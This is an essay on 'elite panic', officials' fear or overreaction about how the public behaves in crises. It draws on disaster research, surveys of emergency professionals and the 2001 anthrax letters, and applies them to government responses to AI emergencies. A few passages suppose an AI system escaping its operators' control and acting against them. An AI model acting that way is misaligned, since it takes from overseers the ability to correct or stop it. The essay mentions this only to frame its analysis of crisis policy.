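# Elite panic and how it could shape government responses to AI emergencies

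## What elite panic means and where the idea came from

Elite panic is fear or overreaction among people in authority during a crisis. They usually fear how the public will behave, and that fear shapes their decisions. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess of Rutgers University coined the term. Disaster researchers use it to describe a recurring pattern in which officials expect people to riot, loot or flee, and respond by withholding information, shifting effort from rescue to policing, protecting themselves first or taking more power. Elites here are people whose position lets them direct others or control information and resources in a crisis, including officials, commanders and the heads of large companies.

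The idea grew out of work on tornadoes, fires and air raids. It matters for artificial intelligence because governments and AI companies now have to plan for AI emergencies, which are fast-moving events that an AI system causes or makes worse and that are serious enough for authorities to consider measures outside their normal routine. Examples could include a wave of automated cyberattacks or a loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. A few people would know much more than everyone else, and they would have to decide what to tell the public, whom to watch and who may go on using the most capable models. Their beliefs about how ordinary people behave under threat would affect these decisions, and people in authority have often been wrong about this.

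### The panic that planners expected

Rulers have long feared crowds, and *The Crowd* (1895), by the French writer Gustave Le Bon, made that fear seem scientific. Le Bon argued that people in a crowd lose their own judgement and catch emotions from one another as they catch diseases. Military theorists adopted this idea after the First World War. The British strategist J. F. C. Fuller, quoted in Palladium's *The Myth of Panic*, predicted that a raid by 500 aircraft would turn London into "one vast raving Bedlam" and bring down the government.

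American officials and advisers made the same prediction about nuclear attack. Project East River, a civil defence study from the Truman years, warned that panic under attack might kill more people than the weapons did. President Eisenhower's head of civil defence went further, saying that the ultimate weapon might be mass panic rather than the atomic bomb. Frank Fremont-Smith, an adviser of the period quoted by Ghamari-Tabrizi, thought the country was "relatively ripe for a panic reaction".

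The armed forces paid for research to predict and shape what American civilians would do after a Soviet nuclear strike. Cécile Stephanie Stehrenberger's *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge* traces this research through three bodies: a group at the National Opinion Research Center from 1949, the National Research Council's Committee on Disaster Studies from 1952, and the Disaster Research Center from 1963. Since nobody could study such a strike, the researchers studied what they considered the closest equivalent, sudden disasters that did their damage in one place.

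Their findings gave little support to the prediction. The 1949 group interviewed almost a thousand people, and its richest case was a tornado in White County, Arkansas. The group reported that even when their lives are at risk, "most people do not lose self-control" (quoted in the blog Atomic Skies, 2014). People might be very frightened, but they acted, alone and with others, to get some control of the situation.

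Charles Fritz had been moving towards this view since the war. He observed the British under bombing for the American air forces, then worked on the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, whose researchers found that morale was higher in many bombed cities than in cities that had been spared. By 1961 he was asking why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions", the central question of his *Disasters and Mental Health*, which was not published until 1996. He thought survivors become friendlier and more helpful than in normal times. E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, at the Disaster Research Center, then studied the gap between such findings and what most people believe. Their *Images of Disaster Behavior* (1971) used the word "myths", and the term stuck. A disaster myth is a widely held belief about behaviour in disasters, such as that looting is rampant, which field research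 has mostly contradicted.

There is a great deal of evidence that panic is rare in disasters. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, the Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance in them. But Clarke (2002) concedes in *Panic*, a survey for general readers, that nobody has made a full count of disasters, so the claim rests on many case studies without proper statistics. Stehrenberger points out that teams who rushed to the scene of sudden, local destruction were badly placed to study epidemics and other slow disasters. The historian Samuel Cohn has partly filled that gap. In Palladium's summary of his work, premodern epidemics almost never led to violence or persecution (the Black Death in Germany and the Low Countries is the exception), but cholera, smallpox and plague did bring disorder in the nineteenth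 century.

The tornado studies apply less well to an AI emergency, which might have no location and nothing to see. Given their findings, though, the burden of proof is still on anyone who predicts mass panic.

### What counts as panic

Much of the disagreement about panic comes from loose use of the word. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, separates two meanings. In everyday speech, panic is extreme and groundless fear. Disaster researchers more often mean flight in which people drop even their strongest obligations, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. In the strict sense, which follows the researchers' usage, panic is flight or grabbing driven by fear, in which people disregard others and their own longer-term interest.

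Behaviour of that kind needs unusual conditions. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four that must usually occur together: people see an immediate threat of being trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Men in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine tend not to panic, because they see no hope of escape.

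The strict kind of panic is hard to find even where most of the conditions hold. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people, nearly all of them close to two side exits. Clarke retells the sociologist Norris Johnson's study of what the guests did. They queued calmly at first. When smoke and flames came into the room, some screamed and pushed, and a few jumped over tables, but they did not strike or overpower the people in front of them. Clarke concludes that more of them would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner.

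People often mistake ordinary reactions for panic. The most common is fear: survivors say "panic" when they describe how they felt, and then describe orderly behaviour. Another is looking for information. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, newspapers reported panic because people were asking about symptoms and filling emergency departments. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University of Colorado, told Jesse Walker in Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't* that this was "rational thinking" by people with limited facts.

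The third is precautionary flight. According to Sandman and Lanard (2005), two risk communication consultants, the Thai government gave its people no warning of the December 2004 tsunami partly because it feared panicking them. A few days later, people were warned that aftershocks might bring another wave. Thousands of people by the sea went to higher ground, as anyone would have wanted them to do before the first wave. No second wave arrived, and the press said they had panicked.

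News media can also report a panic that never happened. A Swedish radio station once broadcast a fictitious bulletin about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues later surveyed the audience and found that fewer than one listener in ten had believed the programme and fewer than one in a hundred had acted on it. They found nobody who had fled. An official who followed the news that evening would have had good reason to think that people were fleeing.

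Quarantelli came to doubt that "panic" belongs in social science. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, agrees that panic flight in the strict sense is rare in disasters, but would rather keep the word and compare the different kinds of panic. These fifty years of disaster research do not cover financial panics, which Quarantelli explicitly excludes. A bank run can happen without anyone losing self-control, because it can be sensible to withdraw your savings if others are withdrawing theirs, even though the bank then fails. The research therefore does not count against an official's fear of a bank run after a cyberattack.

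### Elites who fear panic, cause it or fall into it

For decades, researchers had disputed the claim that the public panics. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) examined the people who make that claim. They proposed three relationships between elites and panic: elites fear it, cause it, and panic themselves. They illustrated these with many examples, including their own research on the anthrax letters of 2001.

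The fear of panic is the easiest to document because officials express it openly. Before 2000, engineers thought computers that stored years as two digits might fail when the date changed. Clarke recalls that Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to withdraw money from banks. John Koskinen, who ran the president's commission on the problem, grew less worried about the machines as the date approached and came to count public overreaction among "the biggest remaining problems".

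Elites can cause panic by creating the conditions for it. In Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a football crowd of about 30,000 people. The exits were locked, and about 130 people died. The crush followed decisions by people in charge, who had created the confined space, the closed exits and the immediate threat. Clarke would not call even this a panic, because the label shifts the blame from the police to the dead.

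The boldest part of the argument is that elites themselves panic. Walker's article gives an example from 2009, when the Egyptian government responded to swine flu by ordering the slaughter of every pig in the country, against the advice of practically every public health expert. But Walker writes that, on a close look, "the panic of the elites looks a lot like opportunism". The pigs belonged to Christian farmers, and a Muslim government may have found the crisis a convenient excuse. Russia and China restricted meat imports in the same weeks, and they may have wanted less foreign competition.

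Clarke and Chess were careful about how much they had shown. They describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive", and in a passage that Walker quotes they admit that the claim about panicking elites is "controversial" among disaster researchers. The caution is in order. They collected cases that fit, and a collection like that cannot tell anyone how often officials keep their heads, or whether elites panic more than other people would in the same seat. (Surveys of what officials believe about the public bear on that comparison.)

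Researchers also apply a stricter definition of panic to the public than to elites. Under the strict definition, pushing towards an exit in a burning room does not count as panic. Elite panic is a broader term for fear or overreaction that distorts decisions. Almost no official in the literature on elite panic fled or trampled anybody, so this research does not show that elites panic in the strict sense while the public does not.

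Still, there is a plausible reason why people at the top would be prone to elite panic. Palladium, drawing on Clarke and Chess, argues that a disaster is the event by which people will judge their leaders, but also when leaders know least about events and have least control over them.

### Tierney, Solnit and "panic panic"

Kathleen Tierney, another disaster sociologist, has given the fullest description of the pattern. Her list, which the writer Rebecca Solnit reproduces in the book *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009), has five features:

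- fear of social disorder
- fear of the poor, minorities and immigrants
- an obsession with looting and property crime
- willingness to resort to deadly force
- action on the basis of rumour

The list fits a wrecked city such as New Orleans in 2005, with shops to guard and streets to patrol, better than it fits a software failure. Rumour and the fear of disorder would carry over easily to an AI emergency, but looting would need a counterpart, perhaps a run on banks or a scramble to copy a dangerous program.

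Tierney also offers one of the better rival explanations. Disaster myths returned to homeland security planning after September 11, and Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, argues that this was no accident. The belief that the public is fragile helps organisations that want more influence over crisis management, because it supports leaving planning to experts and excluding the public. She names the intelligence and defence establishment, security think tanks and the information technology industry. This explanation does not require anyone in those organisations to be afraid, only to be unfamiliar with the research and to gain from the myth.

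Solnit brought the idea to a wide readership. She told Karlin that her essay on disasters went to press the day Hurricane Katrina struck, and that she then watched authorities act on "every standard lie about disaster and human nature". She says more about elites' motives than the sociologists do. In an interview reposted in *Elite Panic* (Schneier, 2013), she said that elites see human nature as "venal, selfish, and essentially monstrous" and believe that only their power keeps everyone else in line. She presents this as an impression, and the disaster studies did not test it.

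Solnit also calls the fear of insurrection "a valid fear", which suggests that elites are not merely mistaken. After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, people turned against the one-party system and civil society revived. If disasters do loosen the hold of those in charge, an official who clamps down may understand the situation well and be protecting his own position rather than panicking.

Having worked for officials, Sandman and Lanard view them with more sympathy. In *Fear of Fear* (2003), they use "panic panic" for the panicky feelings officials have when they wrongly think the public is about to panic, and for the poor decisions that follow, such as withholding facts or reassuring too much. They suspect that officials are projecting their own fear onto the public, since a crisis manager is usually new to crises and afraid of many things, from bad data to losing the job. One official they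 describe writes late at night that she has no idea what she is doing, goes to bed, and gives a good press conference in the morning. Another writes that everyone is panicking, and cites empty shops as evidence on some occasions and full shops on others.

This is testimony from advisers who observed their clients closely, and projection is hard to test. Sandman and Lanard also give a simpler cause, fear of blame. When the World Health Organization issued its worldwide warning about SARS in 2003, critics accused it of spreading needless fear, as it had expected. An official who has seen that happen may play down a danger without believing that anyone will panic.

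### Two opposite errors

A low opinion of the public can push officials' decisions in two directions. The first is towards doing too little about the hazard. In August 1918 New York's health commissioner, Royal Copeland, said there was not "the slightest danger" of an influenza epidemic in the city. On 1 October he announced that the disease "had been checked" and warned against undue alarm. Five days later the city recorded 2,070 new cases in 24 hours, but he did not concede an emergency for another week. Utility staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made a similar mistake in 1979 by not telling the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was. In their case the motive is on record, because they said they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern".

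Officials may also do too much to control the public. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the mayor, Eugene Schmitz, authorised troops and police to kill anyone they found looting. Secrecy, surveillance and curfews are also examples of this error when authorities use them to manage a population they expect to misbehave. A government can make both errors in the same week, because both come from the belief that people who learn the truth will become dangerous.

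That range is also a weakness in the theory. If both reassurances and orders to shoot count as signs of elite panic, almost any bad response can seem to confirm it. Copeland, for example, may have misread the epidemic without fearing how New Yorkers would react. Identifying elite panic therefore requires separate evidence of what officials expected the public to do. Evidence from the time is best, because officials who hid a failure can later say they wanted to avoid panic, which sounds more respectable.

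AI adds a complication because officials may be afraid of the AI system itself. If a government cuts power to a data centre because it believes a model there has escaped its operators' control, it is responding to the hazard, whether the decision is wise or a gross overreaction. The slaughter of the pigs, on its most charitable reading, was the same kind of response. If the government instead hides the event because it expects riots, or begins to monitor people who protest against AI, it is acting on a fear of the public, and only this is elite panic in the classic sense. Access controls, the rules on who may use a model and for what, can come from either fear. A government can keep a model away from a few capable criminals without believing that the population at large will panic.

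Five questions help to tell these things apart in a particular case:

1. What did officials know about the danger, and when?
2. What did they expect of the public, and on what grounds?
3. What did the public do?
4. What did those in charge do about information, force, access and power?
5. What else could explain their decisions?

The second question is usually the hardest to answer because meeting minutes seldom record expectations. The usual candidate answers to the fifth question are ignorance of the facts, fear of blame, institutional interest, opportunism, and the possibility that the officials were right.

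## Do officials misjudge the public more than others do?

The surveys do not show that officials misjudge the public more than other people do. In Britain and Japan, police and emergency managers held somewhat fewer mistaken beliefs about disasters than lay people did, and in Israel the two groups scored about the same. The theory of elite panic therefore cannot depend on elites being unusually ignorant, but it doesn't need to, because the same mistake does more harm when a powerful person makes it. For example, a police chief who wrongly expects looting may take officers off rescue work across a whole city.

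### What the surveys found

Dennis Wenger and his colleagues surveyed American residents for *It's a Matter of Myths* (1975). Drawing on that work, the sociologist Henry Fischer writes in *Hurricane Georges* (1999) that most people in the United States believe in the disaster myths and learn about disasters mainly from the mass media. In 1985, Wenger and two other researchers published a book on disaster beliefs and emergency planning. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* cites it for the finding that police, fire departments, the Red Cross, the military and government officials share the public's belief that disasters cause social breakdown.

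In *Local Offices of Emergency Preparedness (LEMA) Belief in Disaster Mythology*, Fischer and Drain (1993) tested 54 emergency management directors in one midwestern state. The directors averaged 65%, a D grade, on a scale of disaster knowledge, though their predecessors had done worse 15 years earlier. They expected citizens to panic, but they also knew that survivors usually help one another. The study did not test ordinary residents for comparison, so it cannot establish whether the directors knew less than the people they served.

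*Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) reports a British survey in which 448 people rated statements such as "When there is an emergency, mass panic is inevitable" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). On the general statements about panic, 115 police officers averaged 4.07 and 46 civilian safety professionals averaged 3.86, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The 89 members of the public averaged 5.30, and football stewards, who look after crowds part-time and have little training, had the highest average, 5.77.

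The police believed several of the myths. They agreed that emotion overcomes reason in a crowd, that fear spreads by contagion, and that the emergency services are less prone to panic than the crowd, though the public believed this last point even more firmly. Yet the police rejected withholding information more strongly than any other group, with an average of 2.76 against the public's 3.47.

The same survey has the best evidence that these beliefs affect policy preferences. Across all the groups, belief in mass panic accounted for 19% of the variation in support for restricting information, and belief in civil disorder accounted for 23% of the variation in support for coercion. The theory of elite panic depends on roughly this link, but Drury and colleagues point out that a questionnaire cannot show whether people act on such beliefs in a real emergency or bring them up afterwards to excuse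 what they did.

Japanese results are similar. Nogami and Yoshida (2014) asked 300 people about five disaster myths after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and found that people in Japan believe them, as people in the West do. Nogami (2018), in *Disaster myths among disaster response professionals and the source of such misconceptions*, then compared 401 municipal disaster officers with 600 lay people. Both groups believed all five myths to some extent. The officers were less inclined to believe in panic and looting, but the differences were small (correlations of about 0.15), and they were no less inclined to believe the myths about psychological shock and rising crime.

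The results that reflect worst on professionals come from Israel, where Alkalai Tavori and Adini (2024) surveyed 516 police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff and 504 members of the public for *Unraveling myths*. The table shows the share of each group that agreed strongly or very strongly with some of the survey's statements. Disaster research supports only the last statement in the table.

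| Statement | First responders | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Panic is common during disasters | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Massive law enforcement is needed | 89.0% | 78.2% |
| People flee from a disaster area | 82.9% | 81.3% |
| Minimal information reduces panic | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Looting is common | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Disasters bring a high level of violence | 32.4% | 29.6% |
| Disasters amplify solidarity | 84.5% | 74.8% |

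The average responder believed 13.1 of the 19 misconceptions and the average member of the public believed 12.8, a difference that could easily be chance. Even on panic, the gap is smaller than it looks, since the groups' average scores were 4.18 and 4.15 out of 5. The groups differed most clearly over law enforcement, but the survey ran less than four months after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when Israelis of any profession had reason to want more armed protection.

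Some of this disagreement between countries may come from the word "panic". None of the statements defined it, and someone who agrees that panic is common may only mean that people are afraid. Many ordinary people also seem to hold the low opinion of crowds that Solnit attributes to elites. In a survey of 1,006 Berlin residents that Alkalai Tavori and Adini summarise, 62.3% expected most people to panic in a disaster, but at most 11% thought they would panic themselves.

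None of these surveys included ministers, generals or company heads, so no one has yet made the comparison that would best test the theory. The British police who gave their rank ranged from constable to chief superintendent, but Drury and colleagues did not compare the ranks because too few had answered. The Japanese officers and American directors were not top leaders either, though they did plan for emergencies.

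### Why experience corrects so little

The evidence is mixed on whether experience of disasters makes people's beliefs about the public more accurate. Fischer and Drain found that education, training and experience were associated with more accurate beliefs. But among the 183 people in the British survey who reported whether they had been in a mass emergency, experience made no difference to any answer. Drury and colleagues think training explains part of the gap between the police and the stewards, which is plausible, though the two jobs may also attract different people. They also cite Prati and Pietrantoni (2009), who found that police officers with experience of crowd conflict had a more negative view of crowds than officers without it.

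In Israel, 69% of the responders had experienced a disaster directly and 64% had trained for one in the previous five years, compared with 17% and 19% of the public. The two groups still held much the same beliefs. Alkalai Tavori and Adini suggest that experience builds expertise only when people quickly find out whether they judged correctly, and that emergency organisations often lack such feedback.

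Officials who always post guards against looting get no feedback on what would have happened without them. Fischer tells of a police chief who told reporters that looting had threatened to become a problem, but that the National Guard had arrived in time to prevent it. When someone asked how many looters the police had caught, he answered, "None," and added, "but many were spotted by witnesses." The emergency professionals in the Berlin study likewise thought, perhaps correctly for Berlin, that looting was rare because law enforcement was effective.

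Residents also treat good behaviour as an exception. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, some people who saw no panic or looting in their own disaster credited their town's unusual courage, and still expected people in other towns to behave badly.

### Self-interest or honest error

If Tierney is right that the myths serve organisations seeking influence over crisis management, those organisations have little reason to correct them. The myths revived after September 11, even though the evacuation of the World Trade Center had just contradicted them. The idea that the public would panic in a large emergency returned, and it supports another idea that returned with it, that a hierarchy of command and control manages disasters best.

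In *Metaphors Matter* (2006), Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski add that much public discussion assumed people would behave differently in a terrorist attack than in other emergencies. They call this assumption unsubstantiated. It let planners set aside fifty years of research on tornadoes and fires without refuting it.

Officials could also hold these beliefs through honest error. Tierney and colleagues themselves describe how news media favour dramatic and unusual behaviour and employ science reporters but almost no disaster specialists. People who would not gain a bigger budget or a new agency from the myths also believe them readily. British students and football stewards, for example, expected mass panic more than the police did.

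Tierney's argument explains why organisations keep the myths more convincingly than why individuals believe them. Nogami's results are compatible with it. Reliance on the mass media was associated with belief in all five myths among lay people, but with only one among the disaster officers. The officers must have picked up the other four somewhere else, possibly at work.

If self-interest shapes belief, people should believe most firmly in the myths that enlarge their own role. The Israeli responders fit this prediction, since they wanted massive law enforcement more than the public did. The British police do not fit it, since they were neutral about coercion (averaging 3.95) while the public favoured it (4.89). A better test would compare agencies that stand to gain with others in the same country that do not, before and after money becomes available. Internal papers would also help to separate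 self-interest from sincere error. An official who privately plans for a calm public while telling legislators that it will panic is acting from self-interest, while one who wrongly expects panic in both settings is probably sincere.

Conduct alone is weaker evidence of what officials believe, because the same act can have several motives. During Hurricane Gilbert in 1988, Fischer met a city manager who took very public precautions against looting although he knew that it rarely happens. Residents were refusing to leave their homes unguarded, and he wanted them to feel safe enough to evacuate. An observer who saw only the patrols might have mistaken them for elite panic.

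### When looting and panic are real

Officials who expect disorder are sometimes right. In September 1989 Hurricane Hugo wrecked most of the homes on St Croix, US Virgin Islands, and widespread looting followed. According to a news report of the time, *Pentagon Reports Looting in Hugo's Wake*, hundreds of heavily armed military police and FBI agents arrived to stop it.

Quarantelli found the case so unusual that he went to the island three times. In a 2005 account in Reason, he pointed to very rich tourists among very poor residents, and to youth gangs who started the looting and "were simply acting on a larger scale than they normally do". The police were ineffective and corrupt, and many officers joined in. The destruction had also left people with little hope of help.

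Events on St Croix looked more like a riot than a disaster, as Quarantelli (1994) distinguishes the two in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*. In riots, local people loot openly, in groups and with their neighbours' support. In disasters, the few looters usually come from outside, act alone and in secret, and are strongly condemned. Everyday crime also generally falls in disasters. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, recorded burglaries for the month were 425, down from 617 in the same month a year earlier. Police who are busy with rescue may record fewer crimes, but Quarantelli doubts that this explains a fall across nearly every kind of offence. He also allows that where theft is already common and people hardly condemn it, a disaster may change nothing, and outsiders will blame the disaster for the usual thieving.

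The aftermath of the 2017 hurricanes in the US Virgin Islands differed in part from that of 1989. The press reported mass looting and violent burglaries, but Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse found strong solidarity when they interviewed residents. No interviewee cited fear of looting or burglary as a reason for not evacuating.

The list of exceptions is short but contested. Reason lists Homestead, Florida, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and New Orleans in 2005 alongside St Croix, but researchers still argue about how much crime there was in New Orleans. New York's 1977 blackout fits the theory worst. The city was physically intact, and Quarantelli described the crime that followed as a puzzling finding that nobody had explained. The blackout is a more troubling precedent for an attack on a power grid than any hurricane.

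When panic in the strict sense does break out among trapped people, it usually involves few of them, ends quickly and does not spread, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*. The chapter describes P. G. Wood's study of more than 2,000 people who had been in a total of 952 building fires. About 5% did something that increased their own danger, but Wood found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour. According to Alkalai Tavori and Adini, the panic and selfishness that researchers have seen after emergencies occurred in places with deep conflicts, weak infrastructure and little trust in the authorities.

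Hoarding is much easier to set off. As in a bank run, people only have to expect that others will get there first, and the shortages of 2020 showed how quickly shelves can empty. The Berlin figures suggest how calm people could start hoarding. If six in ten residents think most others will panic, it makes sense for them to buy early. In this one respect the myth of panic might be partly self-fulfilling, and an official who tells people not to panic-buy could make the hoarding worse.

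### Threats that nobody can see

The surveys have the same limits as the tornado studies. The Israeli questionnaire defined an emergency as a situation in which people have limited time to flee the risk zone. That definition hardly fits a wave of fraud, a corrupted payment system or an AI model running on computers that nobody has located.

People tend to disbelieve flood and hurricane warnings, look for confirmation and treat any vagueness as a reason to stay put. This pattern probably reverses when the threat is invisible. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* notes that when the threat is unfamiliar or invisible, as in chemical and radiological accidents, people sometimes take a vague or inconsistent warning to mean that the worst is likely. They are then more willing to leave, with or without an order. Communities may also be less united in long-running contamination disasters than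 after a storm.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is the clearest example. The presidential commission learned that officials had hesitated to call for any evacuation because they feared how people would behave. When they did advise pregnant women and preschool children to leave, many others left too. Researchers call departures from outside the official danger area an evacuation shadow, and Tierney and colleagues attribute them to caution, or to warnings that people do not fully understand or trust. Fischer, who lived within twenty miles of the plant, drove his family away because he was worried about his young children, not in a mindless panic. Still, an official who expected more people to leave than were advised to would have been right.

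An invisible threat need not cause panic, even in a confined space. After the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, a passenger told the interviewer Murakami how people had left the train when an announcement warned them of poison gas and told them where to go. They walked a little faster than usual, and nobody pushed. Murakami interviewed only forty victims, so this is suggestive at best.

Officials in an AI emergency may not know which systems are affected or what caused the failure. Any early warning would then be vague, and vagueness about an invisible threat leads people to assume the worst, so officials would have more reason to fear overreaction than they do before a hurricane. Silence would not remove the problem, because customers and the press would notice the failures and supply their own explanations. If officials did stay silent and nothing bad happened, they could believe,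 like Fischer's police chief, that their precaution had worked. Research on warnings favours naming the services at risk, the likely harm and something people can do about it, such as keeping some cash or checking a payment by phone.

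## The anthrax letters of 2001: who was protected first

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that does not spread from person to person. Spores that enter through a cut cause a skin infection, which doctors can usually cure, but before 2001 about three-quarters of patients with the inhaled form had died. According to GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the letters made 22 people ill, 11 with each form. Five died, all from inhalation anthrax.

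Two of the dead worked at Brentwood, the postal centre in Washington that sorted mail for Congress. When a Senate employee opened one of the letters, people nearby had antibiotics within an hour. Brentwood's workers, who had handled the same letter, waited another six days. Clarke and Chess studied these attacks and used them to illustrate their argument about elites and panic. The case also raises the simpler question of whether the powerful get protection first and, if so, why.

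### Six days in October

At 9:45 on Monday 15 October, a member of Senator Tom Daschle's staff cut open a taped envelope on the sixth floor of the Hart Senate Office Building and saw a burst of dust (Hsu, Lukacs and colleagues, 2002, *The Public Health Response and Epidemiologic Investigation*). Police had a positive rapid test by 10:15. At about 10:30 the Capitol's medical office, the Office of the Attending Physician, began taking nasal swabs and handing out three-day supplies of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin (Cipro). Part of the building closed the next morning and the rest that evening.

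By 18 October the office had swabbed 2,172 people, including others on Capitol Hill who asked for it, and more than 2,000 had received a first course of antibiotics. Twenty-eight swabs were positive, including those from all 18 people who had been in Daschle's sixth-floor suite. Investigators eventually advised 625 people to take antibiotics for 60 days, and none of them developed anthrax. Malet, a survivor, recalls in American University's *Twenty Years Later a Survivor and Scholar Reflects on Amerithrax* that staff sneaked in a pizza delivery man during the long wait, and that someone later had to find him and give him medication too.

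The letter had passed through Brentwood three days before it reached that office. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* (Dewan, Fry and colleagues, 2002) traced both senators' letters to one high-speed sorting machine, which processed them between 7:05 and 7:30 a.m. on 12 October. Workers then cleaned the machine with compressed air, which probably blew spores around the building. Four Brentwood workers caught inhalation anthrax, and all four first felt ill on 16 October, the day after the alarm on Capitol Hill.

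A second review, GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), describes the decisions about the building. On 17 October the Postal Service learned that the Senate mailroom had tested positive. It arranged tests at Brentwood, although the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) thought them unnecessary. Two quick tests the next day were negative. A contractor took better samples that evening, but the positive results did not arrive until 22 October. Postal managers also asked for swabs and medication for the workers, but health officials told them neither was necessary.

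Postal officials said that on 20 October, with one worker already in hospital, CDC advised that there was no reason to close Brentwood unless a case of inhalation anthrax was confirmed. Confirmation came the next day. The Postal Service closed the sorting floor, and health officials began to distribute antibiotics. One worker, who had sought medical help on 18 October, died on the 21st. Another died on the 22nd, a day after a hospital had sent him home because his chest X-ray looked normal.

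Closing Brentwood on 15 October would probably not have prevented these four workers' infections, since they fell ill within a day. Antibiotics that week, or a warning to local doctors that Brentwood's workers were at risk, might have saved the two who died. Dewan and colleagues think the antibiotics workers received nine days after the letters came through prevented many further cases.

### Why health officials trusted a sealed envelope

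CDC believed a sealed letter could not release enough spores to infect anyone's lungs. GAO gives several reasons for this belief. No postal worker was known to have caught anthrax from the earlier letters to Florida and New York, and the recovered envelopes had arrived taped and unopened. Spores in nature clump together, and scientists thought a person had to inhale thousands of them to be infected. CDC accepted that a few spores might escape and infect the skin, but it expected gloves to prevent that.

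The first of these reasons was weaker than it looked. Two New Jersey postal workers had sought treatment for skin conditions around the end of September, but CDC did not confirm skin anthrax in any postal worker until 18 October. The first Brentwood diagnosis, on 21 October, disproved the belief. Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey (2002) defend the original reasoning in *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*. In a natural outbreak, the risk generally stays the same once investigators understand it, but an attacker can change it. The October powder may have drifted more easily than the September powder.

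Secrecy made the error harder to correct. On 19 October Army scientists told the FBI that some particles in Daschle's letter were as small as a thousandth of a millimetre, but nobody from CDC or the Postal Service was at the briefing. The Army laboratory could not discuss its results without the FBI's permission. The FBI maintains that it passed the results to CDC's liaison officer on 22 October, but the officer remembers receiving them on the 24th. CDC had an earlier hint on 15 October, when an Army scientist called the spores "weaponized" on a conference call that the liaison officer joined, though the laboratory withdrew the word a day later. Washington's health director first read the word in a newspaper.

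Palm Beach County's health department, in Florida, knew no more about refined anthrax than CDC did, but it did not wait for a positive test before acting. On 12 October it offered antibiotics to the postal workers most likely to have handled mail for the media company where the first victim had worked. The department's director told GAO that the only risk in acting at once was criticism for wasting public money. New Jersey's state epidemiologist, who learned of the offer a year later, said that if he had known at the time, the state would very likely have started testing its Trenton postal centre immediately.

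The table compares when groups of people were first offered antibiotics.

| Group | Contact with a letter | First antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Boca Raton postal workers, Florida | Suspected, no letter found | 12 October |
| Staff of Daschle and the senator next door | In or near the room where it was opened | 15 October |
| Capitol mail handlers | Handled it sealed | By 18 October |
| Trenton postal workers, New Jersey | Handled it sealed | 19 October |
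| Brentwood postal workers | Handled it sealed | 21 October |

GAO's two main lessons were that agencies facing an uncertain and possibly deadly risk should choose the course least likely to harm people and should share information quickly. It added that health officials had not told anyone how uncertain their inferences were. GAO did not judge whether the 2001 decisions were appropriate, although the Postal Service replied as if it had. CDC objected to the word "assumptions" and insisted that it had reasoned from the best available science. In 2002, however, one of its own science officials had told a congressional subcommittee that CDC "clearly did not know what we did not know".

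The Postal Service later showed that it could close facilities as a precaution without long disruption. In November 2003, it closed 11 post offices and other sites after a preliminary test suggested anthrax at a Navy mail facility, without waiting for confirmation. Follow-up tests were negative, and all 11 reopened within two days.

### What officials said and what the public did

On 15 October New Jersey's epidemiologist told Trenton's workers that their chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal". Three days later the Postmaster General stood inside Brentwood with a deputy director of the FBI and assured workers that they were not at risk of inhaled anthrax. These officials evidently believed what they said. They wore no protective equipment, and health officials later advised them to take antibiotics. A CDC doctor also toured the building without protection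 on 20 October. The utility staff at Three Mile Island, by contrast, knew that the accident was worse than they were saying.

The case of a postal centre in Wallingford, Connecticut, comes closer to the withholding of information that the theory of elite panic predicts. The Postal Service received spore counts for the building in December 2001, including about three million live spores in a sample from one machine. A union leader asked for the figures in January and February, but the Postal Service did not release them until September, after he complained to the federal workplace safety agency. It explained that it had been unsure what the numbers meant and could not validate them, and that the state's chief epidemiologist saw no added risk. That may be true, but workers had been deciding, without the counts, whether to keep taking antibiotics. Union representatives said many had stopped,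 or never started, because managers had spoken of "trace" contamination.

Federal officials in general said little. The Nation's *Anthrax Anxiety*, written that week, describes doctors complaining that the CDC gave them little guidance and researchers saying privately that CDC staff were terrified of talking. The biodefence specialist Tara O'Toole told the magazine, "The public is panicking. People need information desperately." In the British survey, the belief that the public panics was associated with support for restricting information, but O'Toole saw panic as a reason to provide it.

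The public mostly asked questions and reported powder. Mott, Treadwell and colleagues (2002), in *Call-Tracking Data and the Public Health Response to Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax*, counted 11,063 calls to CDC's emergency centre between 8 October and 11 November. Of these, 58% were about vaccines, and most of the others were requests for general advice or questions about protective equipment. Laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples, most of them from the environment rather than from patients. The calls and testing were a burden, and hoaxers added to it, but hardly any of the public's behaviour was panic in the strict sense.

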